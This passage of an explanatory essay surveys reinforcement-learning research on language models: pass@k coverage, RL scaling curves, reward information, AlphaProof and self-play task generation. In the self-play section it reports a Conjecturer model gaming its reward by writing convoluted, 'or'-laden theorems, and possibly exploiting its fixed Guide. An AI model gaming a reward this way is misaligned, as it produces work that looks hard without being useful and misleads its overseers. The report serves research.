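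The same kind of practice helps on more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. But these are averages, so they don't show that the base models couldn't solve the problems.

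In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how hard the practice problems for RL should be. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. RL never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the practice problems had 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the models could do reliably.

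Partial credit can get training started when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language based on a 2010 puzzle game, so that no model could have seen a solution. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles in one family and failed every time, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. The team first rewarded the model for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed almost flat for about 450 updates, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

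In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting symbols, such as shortening "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the hardest problems one rule at a time took more tokens than that, and the base model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. During RL, the model began to combine rules into shortcuts that weren't in the pretraining data, such as shortening "bae" directly to "a". It solved some of the hardest problems within 16 attempts.

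They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after teaching it only single steps. RL enabled it to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at four levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits at each level. The starting model rarely solved them even with 64 times as many attempts. The RL-trained model also used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and no training problem had required.

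Some of this novelty comes from the token limit, since a base model with more tokens could have used the slow method. The shortcuts are still new procedures, and Liu's theorem does not allow for them. But they are modest discoveries, because each one combines steps the model already knew. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that needed a qualitatively different strategy from the ones they had practiced, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings after RL. Sun and colleagues also found such problems the hardest, for example predicting the motion of a ball from starting conditions that make its path repeat perfectly.

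### Move 37 under the same test

AlphaGo's imitation policy gave Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. If that policy had picked a move in the same position 10,000 times, the chance of getting Move 37 at least once would have been

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

So by the pass@k test, the best-known example of machine creativity was already present in a policy trained only to copy people.

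Reinforcement learning could produce a leap even if it only finds solutions the base model could already produce. AlphaGo's imitation policy could produce Move 37, but it couldn't distinguish the move from thousands of equally unlikely bad ones. AlphaGo's search could, because it used evaluations learned largely from self-play. A language model may likewise write a brilliant idea once in 10,000 attempts and discard it or never follow it up. Training that makes it choose such ideas regularly would be a real advance, even if pass@10,000 didn't change.

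In mathematics, a base model might not need RL to go beyond human knowledge. If it wrote a valid proof of an open conjecture once in 10,000 attempts, a proof checker could identify that proof. A base model imitates people, but it may still combine ideas in ways nobody has tried.

The conclusion drawn from pass@k also depends on $k$. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would eventually write anything. Success within 1,024 attempts is informative because it shows that the solution wasn't very rare. A solution that appears once in 1,024 attempts has a surprisal of 10 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for Move 37.

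### Long solutions and many rounds of training

A skeptic can reply that one unlikely move is a poor model for a long solution. Suppose a proof needs five unexpected ideas, and at each point the base model produces the right one with probability 1 in 10,000. It would write the whole proof about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which would take around 3,000 years at a billion attempts a second. AlphaZero could make many good choices in a row over a whole game, whereas a base model could find most of the solutions in the pass@k studies in a thousand attempts or so.

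This is a good reply. No form of RL could learn such a proof if it needed a complete success before it could improve, but AlphaZero didn't need a perfect game to start improving. It improved a little, played against the improved version of itself, and improved again. Skeptics now have to show that a language model can't also build on earlier gains.

Repeated rounds of RL could teach a model to produce solutions that the base model would almost never find. Suppose a solution needs five ideas, and the base model uses each idea independently in one of every 1,000 attempts. It then produces the complete solution with probability $10^{-15}$. In each round, developers find easier problems that need only one of the ideas, and RL raises the model's use of that idea to one attempt in two. After five rounds, the model produces the complete solution in about 3% of its attempts.

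If researchers compared each round's model with the previous one, they would find nothing new, because the previous model would usually have produced the reinforced idea within a thousand attempts. But the final model solves a problem that the base model would never have solved. So even if each round of training only makes existing answers more frequent, many rounds together can go far beyond the base model.

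The calculation assumes that each idea earns a reward separately, and that training on one idea doesn't make the model forget the others. Forgetting is a serious danger. After training, ProRL's model could still solve 93% of the questions its starting model could solve. If every round lost 7%, the model could solve fewer than half of those questions after ten rounds, and it might also have lost the rare ideas that later rounds needed.

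In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. Each round began with 256 attempts at every problem to find the ones at the edge of the model's ability. A stronger model then supplied worked solutions to 20 of these, and RL followed. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that gains in coverage can survive repeated RL, but the new ideas may have come from the stronger model's solutions, and AlphaZero had no such help. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest changing the practice problems as the model improves, which would be closer to self-play, especially if the model could invent suitable problems itself.

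### Model sizes and compute

| Study | Parameters | Most attempts per problem | Coverage after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7–32 billion | 1,024 | Usually lower |
| Wu and colleagues | 1–14 billion | 16,384 | Lower overall, higher on a few tasks |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | 100 million | 128 | Higher just beyond the model's ability |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 billion | 128 | From 0 to 100% on one family of puzzles |
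| Abdulsalam and colleagues | About 40 million and 4 billion | 1,024 | Higher when shortcuts were necessary |
| Cai and colleagues | 7–8 billion | 256 | Higher with a teacher, about the same without |

For models of this size, the skeptics are mostly right about familiar mathematics and programming, where RL has mainly made existing solutions more frequent and has often lost some rare ones. But in artificial tasks, RL has built procedures the base model lacked when the model already knew the parts and could earn rewards along the way, so it would be wrong to claim that RL can never do this.

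Neither result necessarily holds for the leading laboratories' systems. The longest run by Yue and colleagues made about 460,000 attempts at 2,000 problems, and Abdulsalam and colleagues used four graphics processors for their main training. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest model in the table, and laboratories have greatly increased their spending on RL since its release. A larger base model can also occasionally solve harder problems, which gives RL more successful attempts to reinforce.

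## Whether the gains continue as training compute grows

AlphaGo Zero kept getting stronger long after it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. People who forecast a similar leap for language models assume that reinforcement learning will keep improving them as laboratories spend more on it. So far it mostly has, but each equal gain has tended to require about ten times as much computation as the one before, and some training runs have leveled off.

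Progress in language models is also harder to measure. An Elo rating has no maximum, so a Go program's rating can rise for as long as the program improves. Researchers usually report a language model's progress as the percentage of test problems it solves. If that score levels off near 100%, the test may only have become too easy, but leveling off at 60% is a sign that training has stopped helping.

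### OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and one against test-time compute. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ord's November 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from the slopes that a hundred times as much RL compute took o1 from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in test-time compute took it from about 20% to 80%.

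A later OpenAI graph extended the RL curve to o3, which was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1. Over the whole range, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. Both graphs show a gain of roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy can't keep rising at that rate for another tenfold increase, because 16 more points would take it above 100%.

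### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study the shape of such curves. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 math problems. They set 1,000 of these problems aside, tested the model on them every 100 updates, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

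$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount $C$ of RL compute, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. The ceiling $A$ is the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and the efficiency exponent $B$ controls how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

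Suppose a model starts at 25% and has a ceiling of 61%, with $B = 2$. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ it reaches 43%. Twice as much compute takes it to about 54%, four times as much to 59%, and ten times as much to 60.6%. Increasing compute from ten to a hundred times $C_{\text{mid}}$ would add less than half a percentage point.

Developers can fit the formula early in a run and use it to predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues combined the best techniques they had tested into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run, then trained for another 50,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. The prediction also held for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. However, these predictions extend to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, and they cover performance on new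 problems from the same collection the model trained on.

The ceiling also depends on developers' choices. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the small model and surpassed that model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how to normalize rewards, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones.

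An S-shaped curve is compatible with growth like AlphaZero's. If $R_0$ is 0 and $A$ is 1, the odds of success are $(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. With $B = 2$, every doubling of compute multiplies the odds by four, without limit. Elo ratings are also based on odds, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten. A ceiling well below 1 would rule out such growth if no change of recipe could raise it.

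The experiments can't show whether such a ceiling exists, because they held the model and the problems fixed. The model kept practicing on the same problems, whereas AlphaZero faced a stronger opponent each time it improved.

### Straight lines and plateaus in 2026

Newer results include both steady gains and plateaus. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. After 200 updates, they fitted both a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an S-curve to each run. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as its S-curve predicted.

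A straight line early in training is weak evidence about what comes later, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight. Cheng and colleagues also predicted mathematics scores more accurately than coding and planning scores. A forecast that RL on mathematics will steadily improve other abilities depends on predicting scores outside mathematics, where their predictions were least reliable.

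Companies with much larger models report sustained gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) showed accuracy rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL updates, both for one attempt and for the best of 16. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen in training.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes in more detail how the company kept performance improving over thousands of RL updates. The base model had a trillion parameters and no earlier exposure to worked reasoning. Some runs collapsed, and returning to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the fault had entered the weights long before anyone noticed. The team instead collected about a million successful solutions from the failed run, trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. It also used this method to transfer progress to newer base models.

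Microsoft AI's graphs combine several training runs on several base models into what looks like one long climb. The maximum answer length also rose from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during that training. The graphs are good evidence that a company can keep improving a model with RL, but weaker evidence of how much a single base model would improve from more compute alone.

Improving the base model seems to matter a great deal. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small chess models, since varying both stages of training in a large language model would cost far too much. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, a straight line described the effect of RL well:

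$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b \,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b$ to the success rate. $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at a chosen reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. Models that predicted human moves better had a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$, and models that had seen more games also had a larger $b$, so they gained more from additional RL compute. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

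Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a given budget between pretraining and RL. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. This supports the laboratories' decision to spend more on RL, but also suggests that they will get less from it if they stop improving pretraining. AlphaZero had no pretraining, so its developers did not face this choice.

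### How many bits a reward carries

Ord's general explanation for why RL needs so much compute is that it gives a model little information per hour of training. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that an hour of RL offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

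The entropy formula used earlier for medical tests gives the information in a pass-or-fail reward. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, one result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when half the attempts succeed. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the model usually learns only that it has failed again, which it could have predicted, and the average is about 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt makes no difference to this number. For attempts of 10,000 tokens each:

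| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 877,000 |

Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. In the earlier example, where the model gave the correct word "Paris" a probability of 0.2, that token carried 2.3 bits of information, about 290,000 times as much per token as RL provides at a 1% success rate. The gap grows as tasks get longer. An agent that writes a million tokens for a software project still gets at most one bit if the only feedback is whether the project works.

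Karpathy made the same complaint in his October 2025 interview with Patel, comparing RL to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work on an attempt for a long time and get only a single score at the end.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Most bits of information in pretraining data concern details that hardly matter, such as whether an author wrote "big" or "large". A reward carries far fewer bits, but they indicate whether the answer was right. Ten bits are enough to pick out the best of 1,000 strategies that a model can already use.

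The longest training run by Yue and colleagues consisted of about 460,000 attempts, so its rewards carried at most 460,000 bits, or 58 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. That was enough to nearly triple the model's accuracy on new problems, although its lower coverage suggests that the rewards mostly selected among methods it already had.

AlphaZero shows that scarce rewards don't have to limit a system to what it already knows. It trained on 44 million chess games. Each ended in a win, loss or draw, which gives at most 1.58 bits of information, so all the results together came to less than 9 megabytes. With these results as its only rewards, AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best chess program in the world. Everything it needed to know followed from the rules, and it could work out the consequences by computation. Much of that computation was search, which gave the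 network a detailed target in every position.

The number of bits a model receives therefore limits how much it can learn from the outside world, but not how much it can work out for itself. This limit should matter least in mathematics, where the axioms already determine what follows, and most in a case like the restaurant, where thinking alone can't reveal what the customers will like.

Developers can also get more information from each attempt. A base model good enough to succeed half the time gets 12 times as many bits per attempt as one that succeeds once in 100 attempts, which may partly explain why longer pretraining made RL more effective in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Microsoft AI got a similar benefit by training only on problems that the current model solved in 10% to 80% of 128 attempts, a range in which every attempt provides at least 0.47 bits. Choosing problems this way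 works only while developers have enough of the right difficulty.

Another option is denser feedback, such as the partial credit that Sun and colleagues gave. A judge can also mark individual steps or explain what went wrong. A written explanation can carry far more than one bit of information, but any feedback from a judge is only as reliable as the judge.

### Training longer and thinking longer

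RL can raise a model's score by making it reason better or by teaching it to make good use of a longer answer. Ord separated the two effects by comparing models at the same answer length, using data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, did only slightly better than its predecessor at the same answer length. Most of its advantage came from answers about 30 times as long, which it could use productively.

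This difference matters for cost. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

Ord also used OpenAI's graphs to estimate how the gains from RL compare with the gains from longer thinking. For o1, the RL curve was half as steep as the test-time compute curve, so ten times as much RL gives about the same gain as three times as much thinking. Matching the effect of 100 times as much thinking would take 10,000 times as much RL. Later models roughly fit this pattern. With ten times as much RL, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3.

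RL may yield weak gains for the compute it uses partly because answers get longer during training. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. If gains depend on the logarithm of the number of updates, this alone would halve the slope of gains against the logarithm of compute.

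Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer outputs, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution. Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on a company's graph, and better RL methods can change those slopes. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when RL was still a small part of training costs.

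Epoch AI also expects the cost of long answers to fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. This is a good reason to doubt that advanced models will stay expensive to use, but it doesn't show that RL will keep producing better models.

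Meta's results are better evidence that training can improve the reasoning itself. Meta penalized Muse Spark for thinking time during RL. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to reach higher scores. Because the model learned to solve the same problems with fewer tokens, extra thinking time can't explain all of the improvement. In Microsoft AI's run, the limit on answer length rose sixteenfold during training, so it is hard to separate better reasoning from the effect of longer answers.

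In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test-time gains. Some models improve with more thinking only up to the largest amount of compute they used on a task in training. Others keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks this kind is more recent and probably speeds up the most impressive advances. If models can extrapolate this way, they can solve problems that would have taken far too much compute to practice on during RL. The 10,000-agent run that solved a Millennium Prize problem is the most striking example of a laboratory using a large amount of compute on a single task.

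AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of its own search, so the network learned to play better from the gains that longer thinking produced. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to reason at length about problems and then train on the solutions. Companies already do something like this when they train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones.

### When RL caught up with pretraining

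The first reasoning models improved quickly partly because RL started from such a small base. Estimates of RL compute as a share of pretraining vary widely:

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | GPU-hours, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
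| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About equal | xAI's launch graph, as read by Ord |

The two smallest figures, for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron, are a poor guide to how much compute new abilities require, because both models first learned to imitate the reasoning of other companies' models. The two DeepSeek figures differ by a factor of five, which shows how uncertain such estimates are even for an unusually open company.

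In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* forecast how long rapid growth in RL compute could last. OpenAI had multiplied its RL compute by ten between o1 and o3, released four months apart. If that pace continued, RL compute would catch up with that of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. For example, growing from DeepSeek-R1's level, about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, to $10^{26}$ would take 7 to 11 months at a tenfold increase every three to five months.

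After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. Epoch AI therefore thought that progress in reasoning models might slow.

Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before RL stopped being cheap to scale. While RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL. To do that with Grok 4, xAI would need five new datacenters for every chip in its existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.

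The forecast that RL compute would catch up with pretraining came true quickly in at least one case, as xAI's graph for Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, two months after Epoch AI's article. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor later disclosed that it had used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same point. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compared the field to pretraining in early 2023, when the cost was putting pretraining out of reach for most researchers.

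The possible slowdown has not appeared in overall measures of progress. In a late 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best available models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and the rate then stayed roughly constant. The change came from OpenAI's models, and progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup was the same one-time gain from large-scale RL, arriving later, though many people credited AI coding agents.

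If nostalgebraist is right, RL raised each company's rate of progress to a new, steady level. Progress would be steady if gains were proportional to the logarithm of compute and compute grew by a constant factor each year. This would count against forecasts that expect progress to keep accelerating, but not against those that expect a leap to come from years of steady improvement.

The index can't show how much of the later progress came from RL. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. OpenAI then solved its pretraining problems and began improving the base model again. Since then, better base models, better RL methods and longer thinking have all contributed, and any of them could have made up for slower growth in RL compute.

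## Attempts to repeat AlphaZero with language models: self-play and board games

Several teams have tried to give language models a challenge that gets harder as they improve, as AlphaZero's opponent did. DeepMind attached AlphaZero's search to a language model that writes proofs. Other teams had models set their own problems or play games against themselves, and a Princeton team built a language model that plays chess.

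### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest system to an AlphaZero with a language model inside. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes a proof as a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a line of code called a tactic, and the game ends when Lean accepts the proof.

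Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof, and then only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 7, the score is −7 instead of −10. This rewards the program for splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters. It generates tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a tree search uses both, as in AlphaZero. Because a tactic can be almost any text, the search considers only tactics that the network generates, and it gets more of them in positions it visits often.

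DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's main library. Reinforcement learning then required far more Lean statements than people had written, because a theorem prover needs a new statement each time, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. A version of DeepMind's Gemini model translated about a million math problems written in ordinary language, many of them several times, into roughly 80 million Lean statements. Even wrong translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, more than the 80,000 used for the main RL run.

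In that run, AlphaProof received a statement and a random instruction to prove or disprove it, and searched until it succeeded or reached its compute limit. The network then learned to predict the tactics in each successful proof and the number of steps remaining at each point, so the next search started from better guesses. It learned nothing from failed searches, whereas AlphaZero learned from every game. A scheduler favored statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches on those it had failed to solve.

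About 90% of the training examples at this stage came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs, and the rest came from the human library. Hubert and colleagues count proof steps and problems, while Silver and Sutton count proofs (100,000 human ones and a hundred million new ones), so their figures don't match exactly. Both describe training that began with a small amount of human data and continued with far more practice.

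As in AlphaGo Zero, the network learned from the results of its own search. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more simulations.

### Training on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again before answering. Gemini writes simpler, more general and otherwise related versions of the problem, then uses the promising ones to write more, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof runs its whole training loop on these variants and the original. It can then learn from the variants it solves even when every direct attempt at the original fails.

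The method works, but it takes a lot of computation. The Olympiad column covers past problems outside geometry, and the Putnam is a contest for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
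| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From 12 hours to 500 days is a thousandfold increase, so each tenfold increase added about 5 percentage points.

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants. It failed on the other two problems, both in combinatorics. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the two systems together had reached the level of a silver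 medalist, with 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

AlphaZero's method can carry over to mathematics, given a proof checker and a very large supply of problems. AlphaProof gained most of its skill from its own experience, but it did not beat the best humans, even with far more time than contestants get. AlphaZero's tree search was also not essential at this level, since language models working in ordinary language won gold a year later. Hubert and colleagues add that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematics continually requires new ones.

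### Models that set their own tasks

AlphaProof depended on a million problems that people had written. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve the problems. Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, the model might propose a program that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, with 83 and 97 as the input. Python runs the program and gets 8,051. The model then receives only the program and 8,051, and has to find an input that produces that output. Python checks the answer by running the program again.

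The solver's reward depends on whether the answer is right. The proposer's reward depends on the share $s$ of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the proposer earns 0.75. It earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves, so it earns the most for tasks the solver can barely solve.

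Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. The mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points although the training used only code. Larger models gained more, with the overall score rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 updates while the other two kept improving.

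In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to AlphaZero by having a model play against itself at tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, with only the final result rewarded. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on an average of eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involved these games. Training the base model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7. Practice against a fixed opponent also helped less, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

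A model that could already reason well, having learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, gained only 1.4 points, from 60.4 to 61.8. Much of the base model's larger gain may therefore come from learning to reason step by step, which ordinary RLVR also teaches. At games, SPIRAL's model did only slightly better than an instruction-tuned model without the self-play. It won 59.5% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over six games, compared with 57.6% for the instruction-tuned model.

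In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model without a verifier. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers match the most common one, which should mean that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 points in general reasoning.

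The majority vote can be wrong. If the Solver makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, training treats that mistake as the correct answer and makes it more common. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost exactly the base model's score.

Li and colleagues blame repeated questions. R-Zero penalizes the Challenger for writing similar questions in one batch, but not for reusing questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only the wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from the same puzzle about cars and wheels. R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that solves it, then penalizes questions whose programs resemble those from any round so far. With this change, the model kept improving for five rounds, but the run was still short because the Solver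 got only 15 updates per round.

### Why the task-setters go wrong

Unlike an opponent in Go, a model that sets tasks has no natural goal such as winning. It is rewarded according to how much the solver struggles, so it can earn reward with tasks that are hard but teach the solver nothing.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long training run on 3,323 Lean theorems. A model called the Conjecturer invented easier theorems related to ones the Solver had not yet proved. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on the Solver's success rate, it learned to write long, convoluted statements. Eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or".

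To fix this, the team added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the Solver's failure rate multiplied by the Guide's score, but it is zero if the Solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest for the Solver. Suppose the Solver proves a clean, relevant theorem in two of eight attempts and the Guide scores it 0.9. The reward is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. If the Solver proves a convoluted theorem in one of eight attempts and the Guide scores it 0.1, the reward is about 0.09.

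With the Guide, the Solver kept proving new theorems for 200 rounds. It took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which the team estimated ordinary RL would have stopped. The 7-billion-parameter Solver eventually proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model, but the comparison is very uneven because the Solver made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem over the whole run, while the larger model made four. The Solver was also training on these theorems, so the result resembles AlphaProof's practice on variants more than a general rise in ability.

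People still had a part in this success. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems invented during a test run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The Guide did not learn during training, so a Conjecturer might learn to exploit it in a longer run.

| System | What decides whether an answer is right | Result | Did improvement continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | 40.2 to 50.4 on code and mathematics | Beyond 200 updates for the larger models |
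| SPIRAL | The rules of the game | 34.0 to 44.5 on eight reasoning tests | Training ended after 400 updates |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 42.6 to 49.1 in mathematics | No, it lost nearly all the gain by round five |
| R-Diverse | Majority vote | 42.6 to 52.6 in mathematics | Yes, for five rounds |
| Self-play with a Guide | Lean | More theorems proved than with ordinary RL | Yes, for 200 rounds |

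*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn from problems it writes itself, because setting a problem is often much easier than solving it. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 takes one step, but finding those factors from 8,051 takes some searching. The model can learn from that search, provided the problem is not so hard that the answer looks random to it.

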